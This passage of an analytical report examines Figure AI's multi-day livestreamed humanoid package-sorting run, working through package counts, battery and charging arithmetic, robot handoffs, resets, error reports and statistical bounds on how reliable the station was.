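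Arithmetic similar to the kitchen example applies to the toys. Each trial had 13 to 15 toys. If each toy was an independent attempt, a 40 per cent chance of putting away all 14 implies a success rate of about 94 per cent per toy, almost exactly the rate at which the 2025 robot placed barcodes correctly. The comparison is rough because the toy trials took place in unfamiliar homes and the sorting test at a familiar station. Still, it suggests that a robot with about the same skill at each step can look unreliable at one job and tireless at another.

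### What Figure has not published

Figure has not released the training data for the May 2026 sorting policy or described it in any detail. It has published nothing for Helix-02 like its June 2025 comparison of 10 to 60 hours of recordings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the faster pace came mainly from better hardware or from many more hours of people steering robots through the task.

*Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports what Figure said about the data in its Helix 2.5 announcement. Helix-02 started from a pretrained vision-language model, and its tasks, including the 200-hour sorting run, used data from the places where the robots would work. Fox also writes that earlier versions of Helix learned factory logistics from data collected where they would operate.

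Because the robots were trained on site, the long run did not test whether they could start work in an unfamiliar warehouse. The lighting, conveyor height and mix of packages may all have been close to those in the policy's training data, which would make unfamiliar situations less common. Training on site is still a sensible way to prepare a robot for a fixed station, and many industrial customers would accept it.

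It is also unclear how general the sorting policy was. Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, which describes two robots tidying a bedroom in under two minutes, attributes the new skills to added data, with no changes to the core algorithm, and says the same underlying approach had been used to learn logistics. But tasks that share an approach can still use separately trained networks, so the robots at the conveyor may have run a version of Helix-02 that could only sort packages.

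Figure has published the size of only one of the three networks, System 0. If System 1 and System 2 have grown since the first Helix, they need more computing power, and so more battery power, per hour of work. The 2025 sorting policy became faster when Figure enlarged part of System 1, so the company had a reason to enlarge it again.

Figure has published no barcode accuracy for Helix-02. This is the most important missing number, because the 2025 tests left open whether a faster network makes more mistakes. At three seconds per package, a robot would place 96 packages incorrectly every hour at 92 per cent accuracy and 12 at 99 per cent, and Figure's published results are compatible with either rate.

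## The eight-hour shift of 13 May 2026 and its extension past 24 hours

The run began with an argument on social media. Scott Walter, a pioneer of robot simulation who co-founded Deneb Robotics in 1985, argued that humanoids would have "limited utility" until they could match human speed and finish an eight-hour shift without intervention, according to Glitchwire (2026). Adcock replied that Figure's robots already did this every day. RoboHorizon's *Figure CEO Claims 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts, Vows Livestream to Prove It* (2026) reports that when pressed to prove it, he said he was texting the film crew and would livestream the next day. He also warned, "High odds something breaks."

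The boast and the warning are compatible, because robots that finish most of their shifts can still have a fair chance of breaking down in any one of them. Adcock did not say how many of the daily shifts had ended early.

The test was more convincing than the one-hour video of June 2025 because Figure announced the day in advance. Figure could have picked the earlier video from several attempts, but this time an early breakdown would have happened in public, unless the "livestream" was really a recording. Alan Timm, a robotics hobbyist who had the stream on while he worked, raised that possibility on the first day in *Figure 03 8 hour shift livestream (sorting packages)* (2026), writing that in Figure's place he would have recorded it beforehand to avoid surprises.

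He partly withdrew the remark the next morning, when the robots were still working and had started wearing name tags. Fox News reported that Figure added the tags after viewers began calling the robots Bob, Frank and Gary. Because viewers made up the names during the stream, footage showing the tags could not have been recorded before it began.

### The work cell

One robot stood at a conveyor and sorted while two others waited on chargers behind it, ready to take over when its battery ran low. Adcock's opening post promised a full shift by "a team of humanoid robots", so the eight hours applied to the station, not to any single robot. The stream also had a package counter.

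Timm was probably right to assume that the conveyor returned the packages to the hopper they had come from. According to Humanoid.guide, the investor Jesse Coors-Blankenship told Business Insider that the conveyor was a large loop that brought the same packages round repeatedly. He described the exercise as a test of reliability, not a realistic measure of what a busy warehouse could process.

Because the packages circulated in a loop, the counter's total included repeat handlings of the same packages. If the loop held 300 packages (an invented number), each would have come round about every 14 minutes at the robots' pace. A real sorting line receives new packages all day, including some nobody planned for, so it is more likely to produce the out-of-distribution situations that can stop a robot. A closed loop can still produce new tangles and awkward positions, but not a new kind of package.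 The Machine Herald's *Figure AI Streams a Fleet of Humanoids Sorting Packages* (2026) lists the mix of packages among the details Figure had not disclosed.

The loop also made mistakes cheap, because a package that landed with its barcode the wrong way could simply come round again.

Some hobbyists questioned why the station needed a humanoid. Messerschmidt (2026) forwarded Timm's notes to the HomeBrew Robotics Club, where Marco Walther replied that the station looked permanent. Walther suggested fixing cameras above the belt and mounting robot torsos on both sides of it, which would nearly double the output and remove the need for batteries. Karim Virani answered that the stream was just a repeatability test. Virani saw a humanoid's real use as walking to the next place in the line that has no dedicated machine and where the temporary worker has called in sick.

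The stream did not test Virani's claim about what the robots are for, though the claim may be right. The robots did one job at one station, and a cheaper machine could probably have done it, since Amazon's fixed arms do similar work.

Sources disagree about where the station was. Humanoid.guide and AI Brief's *Figure AI turns a package-sorting robot into a 24-hour livestream test* (2026), both summarizing the same Business Insider article, place it at Figure's headquarters in San Jose. The Machine Herald, relying on Humanoids Daily, places it at a headquarters in Sunnyvale. A Bloomberg report, published in The Star as *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids’ viral trial run* (2026), calls the company Sunnyvale-based but does not say where the robots were. Either way, the robots were on Figure's premises, where the company controlled the packages, the lighting and the floor.

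### From eight hours to forty

Timm's messages suggest that the robots probably started between about 9:30 and 10:15 on the morning of Wednesday 13 May. A screenshot attached to the first message has the time 10:17 in its file name. Two days later, at 9:27 a.m. Pacific time, Timm wrote that the run was approaching 48 hours.

The robots would have reached eight hours at about six that evening. By then the stream had more than 1.5 million views, according to Humanoid.guide, and it had passed 3 million by the 24-hour mark. TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* gives 10 million for the original video. Most viewers probably watched only briefly, and TechRadar's own reporter did not see the full eight hours, but with so many people dropping in, a long stoppage would have been hard to hide. IEEE RAS's *Robots in Society, Business and Culture* (2026)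 records that some viewers talked to the robots in the live chat and that one suggested a cigarette break.

Adcock later explained that the goal had been eight hours and that Figure decided to keep the robots running after a first day with "zero failures". The company seems to have extended the run in steps. TechRadar reported a plan to try for 24 hours, while heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* says Figure first extended the shift to 20 hours and later to 200.

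The robots worked through the night. *Figure AI's Robots Work 17-Hour Shift, Sort 22,000 Packages* (Ticong, 2026) reported that they had passed 17 hours and 22,000 packages. The 17-hour mark would have come at about 3 a.m. in California.

The robots passed 24 hours on Thursday morning. Adcock called this "uncharted territory", which suggests the daily shifts he had mentioned to Walter were much shorter. He also said a failure was statistically likely at some point, Glitchwire reported.

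Later on Thursday, Figure announced that the run had reached 30 hours and more than 38,000 packages with no downtime. By early Friday, it was close to 40 hours and 50,000 packages.

On Thursday afternoon, the second day, Figure replaced Frank with a robot named Rose, according to Timm, who had seen no explanation. TechRepublic instead describes Rose as a fourth robot that joined the other three. Either way, at least four robots worked during the first 40 hours. If Frank had developed a fault, the work could still have continued without a break, because Figure planned for a robot with a hardware or software problem to walk off for maintenance while another took its place.

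### The package count

The published package counts at the 24-hour mark appear to conflict. TechRepublic and Fox News give more than 28,000, while the two summaries of Business Insider's article give more than 30,000. A count of 28,000 implies an average of about 3.1 seconds per package, slightly slower than the three seconds Adcock gives for people, while 30,000 implies about 2.9 seconds.

Both counts can be correct, since "more than" makes each of them a minimum. But the lower count, 28,000, also seems to predate the 24-hour mark. Traders Union's *Brett Adcock notes humanoid robots have sorted over 28000 packages continuously* summarizes a post in which Adcock gave that figure with two hours still to go. Other outlets probably reported it as the 24-hour count once the robots reached the mark.

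The next published count supports this explanation. The Machine Herald reported a total of 33,137 packages at about 26 hours. If the robots had sorted only 28,000 by hour 24, they would have had to sort the next 5,137 in two hours, at 1.4 seconds each. If they reached 28,000 at hour 22, they had four hours, or 2.8 seconds per package.

The only exact count from this period is 33,137 packages, an average of about 1,275 an hour. The table compares the other counts with what the robots would have sorted at that constant pace.

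| Hours | Packages reported | Seconds per package | Expected at 1,275 an hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 17 | more than 22,000 | 2.8 | 21,675 | Ticong |
| 22 | more than 28,000 | 2.8 | 28,050 | Traders Union |
| 24 | more than 28,000 | 3.1 | 30,600 | TechRepublic |
| 24 | more than 30,000 | 2.9 | 30,600 | Humanoid.guide |
| About 26 | 33,137 | 2.8 | 33,150 | The Machine Herald |
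| 30 | more than 38,000 | 2.8 | 38,250 | TechRepublic |
| 38 | nearly 50,000 | 2.7 | 48,450 | The Machine Herald |
| More than 40 | more than 50,000 | 2.9 | 51,000 | TechRepublic |

Every row except the first of the two for 24 hours fits a single pace reasonably well. The small differences in the third column mostly come from rounding. A higher true count would lower the time per package, but several of the times are also minimums, and a longer true time would raise it. At Ticong's milestone, for example, the robots could have been running for 17 to 18 hours and sorted 22,000 to 23,000 packages, which gives 2.7 to 2.9 seconds per package.

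The robots averaged about 2.8 seconds per package, including the time they took to change places. That is about 43 per cent more packages per hour than Figure's fastest test result from June 2025, and slightly faster than Adcock's figure for people. Viewers saw some packages land the wrong way up, but if those count, the robots seem to have met Walter's condition on speed.

All these counts come from Figure, and both Ticong and TechRepublic note that nobody had independently audited the run. But viewers could easily check the speed by counting packages for ten minutes, since 1,275 an hour is about 210 in that time. Timm, who seems to have compared the counter with the robot's work at least informally, thought the counter was, if anything, too low.

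The averages are less useful for detecting stoppages. A half-hour break in the first 26 hours would have changed the average by only about 2 per cent, or roughly 0.05 seconds per package, too little to show up in rounded counts. The evidence that the line kept moving is the video and the number of people watching it.

### What the extra hours added

Eight hours without a stoppage is limited evidence of reliability. At the robots' pace, a shift covers about 10,200 packages. If a fault stopped the work once in every 3,400 packages on average, or about every 2 hours 40 minutes, about one shift in 20 would still pass without a stoppage. This follows from (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of a fault on each package and *n* is the number of packages. One clean shift therefore suggests that the fault rate isn't much higher than this, but it can't show that most shifts would be clean.

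The same one-in-20 standard gives stronger results as the run gets longer:

| Hours without a stoppage | Packages | Average time between stoppages is probably at least |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10,200 | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 24 | 30,600 | 8 hours |
| 40 | 51,000 | 13 hours 20 minutes |

By this measure, the robots had to work for 24 hours before the stream gave good evidence that they averaged at least eight hours between stoppages. If stoppages come at random and average eight hours apart, only 37 per cent of eight-hour shifts will have none. If Figure's robots did finish such shifts without stoppages every day, the company's own records would be much better evidence than one public run.

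Figure extended the run only because it was going well, but the result isn't misleading. The stream was already public, so the audience would have seen any failure during the extra hours. The formula assumes a constant risk of failure, and the calculation relies on Figure's statement that nothing counted as a failure.

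## Batteries, charging and handoffs among three robots

The robots took turns at the conveyor and recharged in between, a routine Figure had tried before. In February 2026 the company said seven of its robots were working day and night at headquarters and relieving one another as their batteries ran down. The Rundown Robotics' *Figure's 24/7 humanoid staff* noted that the company had not explained what those robots did all night, whereas in May people could watch the robots work.

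### The battery and the charger

Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* gives the battery's capacity as 2.3 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and its running time as five hours "at peak performance", a phrase the company does not define. Using 2.3 kWh over five hours means an average draw of 460 watts.

Figure's first robot carried its battery in a backpack. Figure 03 has its battery inside the torso, where the steel and aluminium case forms part of the robot's frame. This saves weight and space, but it probably makes the battery hard to remove quickly, and the robot has to stop working while it charges. The Walker S2, a humanoid from the Chinese company UBTech, walks to a station, takes out its own empty battery and puts in a full one, according to the newsletter Ready for Tomorrow. Figure's method needs spare robots, which cost far more than the spare batteries UBTech's method needs.

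A Figure 03 charges wirelessly while standing on a charger. Alternating current in the charger creates a changing magnetic field, which drives a current through coils in the robot's feet. The robot doesn't have to line up a plug, and there are no exposed contacts to wear out.

The stand charges at 2 kilowatts, so an empty 2.3 kilowatt-hour battery needs at least 69 minutes. RoboHorizon's *Figure's Humanoid Robots Now Work 24/7, Never Calling in Sick* (2026) says a full recharge takes about an hour. Both can be right, because the robots return to their chargers with about 10 to 15 per cent left, according to Sourcery's *First-Ever Full Tour of Figure's Humanoid HQ*, an account of a visit with Adcock. Filling the rest takes 59 to 62 minutes.

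These times assume that all 2 kilowatts reach the battery and that charging continues at full power to the end. In practice some energy is lost between the coils, and lithium-ion batteries accept less current as they approach full charge.

### What happens at a handoff

By the company's account, a handoff goes roughly like this:

1. The working robot's charge falls to a set level, or the robot develops a fault.
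2. It sends a request for a replacement over the robots' network.
3. A charged robot steps off its stand and walks to the conveyor, which also frees the stand.
4. The first robot moves aside and the second starts sorting.
5. The first robot walks to the free stand and positions its feet over the coils. If it has a fault, it goes to a maintenance area instead.

Three robots working this way need only two stands, which fits Humanoid.guide's description of two robots waiting on chargers while one worked.

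Accounts differ on what coordinates the robots. The Rundown Robotics credits Helix-02 with directing the whole group, but Figure, in a post about its factory, describes a separate fleet management system that assigns robots to jobs and tracks their health, location and status. The company's own description is more reliable here, and it suggests that Helix controls each robot's body while more ordinary software schedules their turns. That would not make the run less autonomous, since neither part requires a person, but some of the credit for the 24 hours would belong to the scheduling software.

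Sourcery reports that a swap takes about 30 seconds. With one-hour turns, a 24-hour run includes 23 handoffs. If the conveyor had no robot for the full 30 seconds each time, the team would have lost 11.5 minutes of sorting and left about 240 packages unsorted, less than 1 per cent of the total. The actual shortfall was probably smaller, because RoboHorizon says the replacement is back at work before the first robot has settled on its charger.

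Handoffs also add risk, so short turns made the run harder in this respect. A robot that only sorts can stay in one place, but one that takes turns has to walk past a conveyor and another robot, stop in the right position and later find its charger. Suppose, for illustration, that each handoff works 99 per cent of the time. All 23 handoffs in a day would then succeed 79 per cent of the time (0.99²³). If the robots worked for three and a half hours at a stretch, they would need only six handoffs, and the chance would rise to 94 per cent.

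### How long one robot can work

Published working times range from one hour to five. The last column shows the average power the robot would draw if it used its whole battery in that time.

| Basis | Hours | Average draw in watts |
|---|---|---|
| Figure's specification | 5 | 460 |
| Sourcery, from the headquarters tour | 4–5 | 460–575 |
| heise online, on the May run | about 4 | 575 |
| Adcock's lower estimate | 3–4 | 575–770 |
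| Turns that Timm saw on the first day | about 1 | 2,300 |

The first four rows are fairly easy to reconcile. A robot that could run for five hours on a full battery would reach the 10 to 15 per cent mark after 4.25 to 4.5 hours. Fast sorting may use more power than whatever task Figure measured for its specification, since the arms start and stop every few seconds, so three to four hours seems reasonable for this job.

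Timm saw the robots work one-hour turns at the conveyor, but they may have been able to stay longer. He posted the observation at about two in the afternoon, when the run was at most four to four and a half hours old, so he could have seen no more than four handoffs. The robots may have kept to a different schedule at night or on later days.

Timm suggested that the turns might be short because the battery lasts only an hour at this level of activity or because the robot needs to cool down. He concluded that continuous work currently took three robots.

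### Two robots had enough energy for the job

Whether the station needed three robots depends on how fast they use energy and how fast they get it back. A robot that draws power *P* for *t* hours uses *Pt* of energy. At charging power *C*, it needs *Pt/C* hours to replace that. The number of robots required to keep one station going is the length of the whole cycle divided by the working part:

(*t* + *Pt/C*) / *t* = 1 + *P/C*

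With a draw of 575 to 770 watts and a 2,000-watt charger, keeping one robot working at all times takes 1.29 to 1.38 robots. One would not be enough, because it would spend five to seven hours of each day charging. Two would be more than enough, and the third was a reserve. While one robot worked for three or four hours, the other would recharge in 1.15 hours and then stand ready for about two to three more hours.

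Two robots would be enough even if charging were much slower than the formula assumes. The average charging power only has to match the working robot's draw. Losses and the slowdown near full charge could therefore cut the 2 kilowatts by 60 per cent before a third robot became necessary.

Battery size cancels out of the formula because a larger battery would lengthen the turns and the charging time by the same proportion. There would be fewer handoffs, but the same number of robots. A more efficient robot or a faster charger would reduce the number, though a single station would still need at least two robots unless they could charge while working.

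That last option may be plausible for this kind of job. Figure says a Figure 03 can work almost continuously if it can step onto a charging mat part of the time. A package sorter hardly moves its feet, so a mat in front of the conveyor could in principle supply more power than the robot uses. Figure hasn't said whether the robot can handle packages while charging. In May, the robots walked to stands behind the station to charge, as heise online also describes.

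### Why the turns may have been so short

If an hour of sorting drained the battery, the formula would give 1 + 2.3 / 2 = 2.15, and Timm would be right that the station needed three robots. But the robot would have to draw 2,300 watts, five times the average in Figure's specification. Nearly all of that would become heat, about as much as a household fan heater gives off.

At the more likely draw of 575 to 770 watts, a robot uses about 0.6 to 0.8 kWh in an hour, a quarter to a third of its battery, and could regain that in 17 to 23 minutes. With three robots on one-hour turns, each had two hours off between turns. Charging slows as the battery nears full, but even if it took twice as long as calculated, the robot would have had more than an hour to spare, so the need to recharge doesn't explain turns this short.

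Heat might limit how long a robot can run. The robot does very little lasting work on the packages, so almost all the energy it draws turns into heat in its motors, gears and chips. A mixture of metal and plastic plausibly needs 700 joules to warm each kilogram by one degree Celsius. At that value, an hour of sorting would warm a 61-kilogram robot by roughly 50 to 65 degrees if no heat escaped. The robot therefore has to lose most of its heat while it works.

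The heat in a motor's windings grows with the square of the current, and the motor needs current to hold an arm out even when the arm isn't moving. Motors in the forearms and wrists work constantly and have little surrounding metal to carry the heat away. Figure 02 had trouble with heat in its forearms at BMW, so the forearms and wrists would be the first place to look for overheating.

The battery is a less likely cause. At a constant voltage, charging at 2,000 watts takes 2.6 to 3.5 times the current that the robot draws while sorting. Because resistive heating grows with the square of the current, the cells produce roughly 7 to 12 times as much heat during charging as during sorting. Figure built the cooling parts into the battery case for this reason, and says that blown air cools the battery enough during fast charging. The robot's arms may therefore cool down while it charges on its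 stand, even though its battery is warming up.

Whether an hour is a real limit depends on the temperature at which the robot's motors level off. A motor warms quickly at first and then more slowly, until it loses heat as fast as it produces it. If that final temperature is safe, the robot can work until its battery runs low. If it is too high, the robot has to stop before the motor gets that hot, and it can work for as long again once the motor has cooled.

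The evidence weakly favours the first case. Heise online's figure of four hours and Adcock's of three to four would be odd if the robots always overheated after one. In the February routine, robots also worked until their charge was low, though some may have been greeting visitors or walking around, which is easier on the arms than moving 1,275 packages an hour. Temperature readings from the arms at the end of a turn would settle the question, but Figure has published none.

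Caution would also explain the schedule. A robot that left after an hour still had 67 to 75 per cent of its charge, so if its replacement had failed to arrive, it could have continued for another hour and a half to two and a half hours before reaching the usual docking level. A robot relieved at 10 per cent would have had perhaps 20 or 25 minutes left. Many people were watching, so it made sense to keep every battery well charged. Frequent handoffs also spread the wear among the robots.

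### What the extra robots cost

Using three robots for one position triples the equipment cost, but the effect on cost per package depends on each robot's price and how many hours a day the station runs. eWeek's *How Much Does a Humanoid Robot Cost?* (2026) found that many of the most advanced industrial humanoids still had no public price in August 2026. Sacra puts Figure's commercial price at roughly $1,000 per robot per month, including maintenance. Sourcery reports that a Figure 03 costs "well under $100,000" to build.

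The table covers both, based on 1,275 packages an hour and, for purchased robots, a price of $100,000 and a three-year working life with no repair costs. The first column of results is for a large site where stations share their spare robots. Ten stations would need 13 or 14 robots by the formula above, or up to 1.4 per station.

| Cost in US cents per package | 1.4 robots per station | 2 robots | 3 robots |
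|---|---|---|---|
| Rented, working 24 hours a day | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Rented, working 8 hours a day | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Bought, working 24 hours a day | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Bought, working 8 hours a day | 1.25 | 1.79 | 2.69 |

If a worker costs an employer $20 an hour (an assumed figure) and sorts 1,200 packages an hour, the labor costs 1.67 cents per package. A robot's electricity, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, costs about a hundredth of a cent per package.

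At Sacra's rental price, even three robots per station would be cheaper than a person, whether they worked one shift or three. If the robots are purchased and work a single shift, two or three per station cost more per package than the worker, but a shared pool of reserve robots costs less. The rental price may not last, because at $1,000 a month, a robot that cost $50,000 to build would take more than four years to pay for itself, even without repairs.

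The calculation leaves out the cost of misplaced packages and of any staff who look after the robots. TechRepublic notes that buyers still lack the uptime and cost data needed to fill such gaps.

It may also understate the reserve. Figure replaced or supplemented the original three robots on the second day, which was easy because it had built more than 350 Figure 03s and kept a few hundred robots on its campus. A warehouse that rented only three would have no spare. If one developed a fault, the other two could still keep the station running as far as charging is concerned. A second fault would leave one robot, and the conveyor would stop whenever that robot had to charge.

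## Recovery from errors and what "without failure" meant

Figure reported zero failures on days when viewers watched its robots knock packages off the belt. The company never defined "failure", but its reports make sense if the word meant a stop of the whole station. Three levels of trouble are possible at a station like this:

- **A package error** affects one package. The robot drops it, misses it or sets it down with the barcode the wrong way, and the work goes on.
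- **A stuck robot** handles nothing for a while. It may keep reaching for a spot where there is no package, or waver between two packages.
- **A station stop** means that no robot is sorting and none is about to take over.

Figure has described a remedy for each level, and each one also helps to keep small problems from growing into larger ones.

### Correcting, resetting and replacing

The control policy handles the smallest mishaps while the robot is still moving. According to Figure, the June 2025 policy already did this when a package shifted or a grasp went wrong. The policy doesn't need a separate error detector because it sets new targets from fresh readings, but it depends on training recordings that contained similar mishaps. It can't recover a package that the belt has carried out of reach or that has fallen to the floor.

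A robot that can't correct itself in this way may need an automatic reset, which returns it to a known starting state. According to Glitchwire, Adcock said that Helix triggers a reset when the robot gets stuck or the policy goes out of distribution, and that viewers would occasionally see this happen.

Pain (2026) gives the fullest description of a reset in *I'm Watching a Humanoid Robot Sort Packages*, a blog post from the eighth day. The robot often misjudged depth and closed its hand about an inch short of a package. After five or six misses in a row, it raised its arms to chest height, repositioned its feet and started again. The video review *Tesla Robot RIVAL Livestream* highlights two similar moments from the first shift. In one, the robot suddenly stood up straight, adjusted its stance and went back to work. The other came at package 4,150, a little over three hours into the run.

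A change of posture can help because the policy's next movement depends on what the robot senses and on its body's recent positions. If the robot misses a package without moving it, the next camera images look much like the last ones, and the robot is likely to repeat the same reach. Standing up changes both the camera's viewpoint and the recent positions, which may be enough to stop the repetition.

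A reset doesn't rearrange the packages, though. Pain saw the robot hesitate over some heaps until a package moved or the reset began. He also thought someone off camera was nudging packages down the chute with what looked like a broom handle. If so, the robot had help with some of its recoveries.

During one of the resets in the video review, packages stopped arriving, and the reviewer wondered whether the robot could control the conveyor that fed it. Figure has not explained why they stopped. A pause makes recovery easier, because a 20-second reset would otherwise add about seven packages to the pile at the run's average pace.

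The last remedy is to replace a robot that has a hardware or software problem. It walks off for maintenance and another takes its place, as in a battery handoff. Particle.news' *Figure AI Pushes Humanoid Robots to 40+ Hours in Livestreamed Warehouse Test* describes robots diagnosing their own problems and walking away during the run, but it summarizes company posts and press coverage. The most likely example is Frank, which Rose seems to have replaced on the second day for unknown reasons.

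This remedy works only if the robot can still walk. A robot with a failed knee motor, unlike one with a damaged finger, may block the place where its replacement needs to stand, and a fall is worse. Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot from Agility Robotics, fell a couple of times during about 20 hours of demonstrations at a trade show in March 2023, according to PolitiFact. The company put its success rate at 99 per cent and said that a software bug or minor sensor error had probably caused the fall that spread on social media. Nobody reported a fall in Figure's May 2026 run, which suggests that Figure 03 balances well enough for this job.

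### What Figure has not explained about resets

It is unclear how Helix-02 detects that it is out of distribution. A stuck robot is fairly easy to detect with a timer or a count of missed grasps. An unfamiliar situation is harder to recognise, because a network of this kind produces joint targets for any input, and those targets don't show whether the input was familiar. Engineers can compare new camera images with the training data, or run several networks and check whether they disagree, but Figure has not said whether it does either.

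What viewers saw mostly fits the simpler explanation, that a counter or a time limit triggered the resets. The robot reset after five or six misses, but it could have reset before the first if it had recognised the unfamiliar scene itself. In one incident in the video review, the robot swept a red package off the belt while reaching for a black one, then seemed to recalibrate before continuing. That reset is harder to explain, and may have been a response to the lost package or a coincidence.

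Making such a trigger more sensitive leaves the robot grasping at empty air for less time, but it also interrupts good work more often. Adcock didn't say in his description how sensitive Figure made the trigger, or whether it is part of the neural network or the ordinary code around it.

Figure has not published the number of resets either, and it can't be inferred from the package count. If a reset took 15 seconds and happened ten times an hour, the robot would lose two and a half minutes per hour, and its average would rise from 2.7 to 2.8 seconds per package. A robot that had no resets but worked slightly more slowly would produce the same total. Someone could count the resets in the recording, but the observers discussed here did not.

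The number of resets matters because frequent resets would mean that the policy often fails and that automatic recovery hides the failures. Automatic recovery is useful to a customer either way, but a policy that needs it ten times an hour on a familiar belt would probably need it much more often with unfamiliar packages.

### The errors people saw

The robots seem to have had more trouble with boxes than with bags. On the first day, Timm thought they placed soft packages almost perfectly, but he saw many boxes with the label facing sideways. Thomas Messerschmidt, who had forwarded Timm's notes to another robotics club, also saw the robots place several boxes the wrong way.

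This reverses the expected order of difficulty, since soft packages had been harder to grip and scan. The packages' shapes may explain the difference. A flat bag has two large sides, so a single flip corrects a label that faces up. A cube can rest equally well on any of its six faces, so if the label is on a side, the robot has to make a quarter turn in the right direction to get it face down.

Other errors involved packages that never reached the scanner. Timm saw a soft package fall off the side of the conveyor, and heise online mentions a package that landed on the floor. In the video review, a robot preparing to move a white package knocked a box off the belt. That accident and the one with the red package both happened while the robot was handling a different item. In 2025 Figure had praised its robot for learning to push one package while reaching for the next. This technique saves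 time but may also cause such collisions.

Estimates of how often the robots made mistakes vary widely:

- Karim Virani, who replied to the forwarded notes from Timm, saw one error in five minutes, or one in about 104 packages at the run's average pace. So small a sample is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from far below 1 per cent to about 5 per cent.
- Pain thought that the robot flung about one package in a hundred off the side of the belt and placed others the wrong way.
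- The reporter for TechRadar, who watched part of the first shift, saw correct sorting with a couple of exceptions.

None of these is a systematic count. Pain's figure of one package in a hundred works out to about 12 an hour, which would empty a loop of 300 packages (a hypothetical number) in about a day. So the true rate must have been much lower, or the packages fell somewhere that returned them to the loop, or somebody kept putting them back.

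Pauses are the least well documented of the reported errors. OECD's *AI-Powered Humanoid Robots Spark Job Loss Concerns in US Logistics Warehouses* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, mentions occasional pauses for errors, but an AI system wrote its summary. Pain and the video review are better evidence because both describe particular pauses and what the robot did next.

### Howard's criticism

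Ayanna Howard, a roboticist and dean of engineering at Ohio State University, was impressed that the run appeared to continue for so long without a failure. But she told Business Insider that the machines still looked more like a "science project" than systems ready for real logistics work, according to Humanoid.guide. She objected to the narrowness of the task and to the robots' accuracy, having seen packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and one knocked off the conveyor.

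Adcock's claim can still be true despite this criticism because it was about the station rather than each package. He wrote of continuous autonomous operation, which a box with its label on the side doesn't interrupt.

Figure could report zero failures even if many packages were misplaced. At the 95 per cent placement rate it advertised in June 2025, about 1,400 of 28,000 packages would be misplaced, or roughly one a minute. The actual number misplaced in May 2026 is unknown.

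Howard was therefore right about what a customer needs to know. A parcel company pays for packages that get scanned. A robot that never stops can still create work for the people downstream, and a customer can't tell how much from the "zero failures" claim.

### Several meanings of failure

Even for the station, the claim varied by source. At 30 hours, Figure wrote that there had been no downtime, TechRepublic reported. The next day, Adcock told Bloomberg Television that there had been about 50 hours without intervention, according to Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoid robots sort packages without intervention*. After the run ended, Interesting Engineering, as quoted by Human Progress, wrote that there had been no hardware failure, and heise online used similar wording.

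These claims are not equivalent, because a robot can break without causing downtime if another quickly replaces it, and a station can stop even when every robot is working properly.

Figure's stated end point was no clearer. The company said it would continue until "robot failure", according to The Rundown Robotics' *Figure’s humanoid bingewatch is still ongoing*. OODA Loop's *Figure AI’s humanoid robots sort 88,000 packages in 72 hours* interpreted this as a physical breakdown. By that standard, the stream should arguably have ended on the second day if Frank left because of a fault, but not if Frank left for some other reason.

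The most exact definition came from Polymarket, a betting site that offered a market on how long the robots would last. According to Polymarket Explorer's *How long will Figure's F.03 Robots Run Without Failure?*, a failure began when the package counter did not rise for two minutes in a row. The robots would normally handle about 42 packages in that time. The rule ignored package errors and short resets, and anyone watching the stream could apply it.

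The table applies three standards to four invented events.

| Event | Package error | Hardware failure | Two-minute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A box lands with its barcode facing sideways | Yes | No | No |
| A stuck robot resets and resumes after 20 seconds | No | No | No |
| A robot with a broken finger leaves, and another is sorting 30 seconds later | No | Yes | No |
| A healthy robot resets again and again while the counter stands still for three minutes | No | No | Yes |

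Something like the last event may have happened, judging by the betting prices. Orrery's *Will Figure's F.03 robots run for at least 200 hours without failure?* (2026), a page that tracks the market, shows the price of a "yes" falling from about 64 cents to 1 cent within an hour, late on the evening of 17 May, California time. The robots had been working for about 109 hours by then. Orrery's *The market moved* shows the price of a first failure between 100 and 200 hours rising to 99 cents.

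The simplest explanation for the fall in price is that traders saw the counter stand still for two minutes, but this is far from certain. Orrery gives no cause for the fall, the market had not settled at that point, and it was so small that modest bets could move the price. The market was also scheduled to close at about hour 175, before the run could have reached 200 hours. But traders had known the closing time all along, so it doesn't easily explain a sudden collapse.

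If the counter did stop, Figure's claim of 200 hours without a failure would be false by the only precise standard anyone had published, though it could still be true by the company's own standard, which is unclear.

### How much reliability a clean run proves

If we assume for now that the station had no failures, we can extend the one-in-20 standard used for the first 40 hours to a run of any length. If failures come at random at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). This chance falls to 5 per cent when λ*T* = ln 20, or about 3.

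Statisticians therefore use 3/*T* as a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Its reciprocal, *T*/3, is the corresponding lower bound on the mean time between failures.

| Hours without a failure | Failures per day, at most | Mean time between failures, at least | Chance of a clean eight-hour shift, at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 20 minutes | Almost none |
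| 8 | 9 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 5% |
| 24 | 3 | 8 hours | 37% |
| 200 | 0.36 | 67 hours | 89% |

The one-hour run of June 2025 could therefore have come from a robot that stopped every 20 minutes on average and had a lucky hour. The 200-hour run rules out a rate close to that, and even its pessimistic estimate makes an eight-hour shift without a stop likely.

These are limits, and the true figures may be much better. A station that fails once a year would also produce 200 hours without a failure. But a cautious buyer has to plan for the limit, and at 0.36 failures a day per station, a warehouse with 50 stations could have 18 stops a day. To support a mean time between failures of 1,000 hours, Figure would need 3,000 hours without a failure. That would take one station 125 days, or ten stations running at once 12.5 days.

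One failure in *T* hours weakens the result but doesn't invalidate it. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/*T* to about 4.74/*T*. If the counter's apparent stop on 17 May was the only failure in the 200 hours, the station's mean time between failures was probably at least 42 hours. The betting market covered only the first failure, so its prices provide no information about later ones.

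### A reliable station from less reliable robots

The 67 hours apply to the station. Individual robots could have been much less reliable, because a station with a spare stops only if a second robot fails before someone repairs the first.

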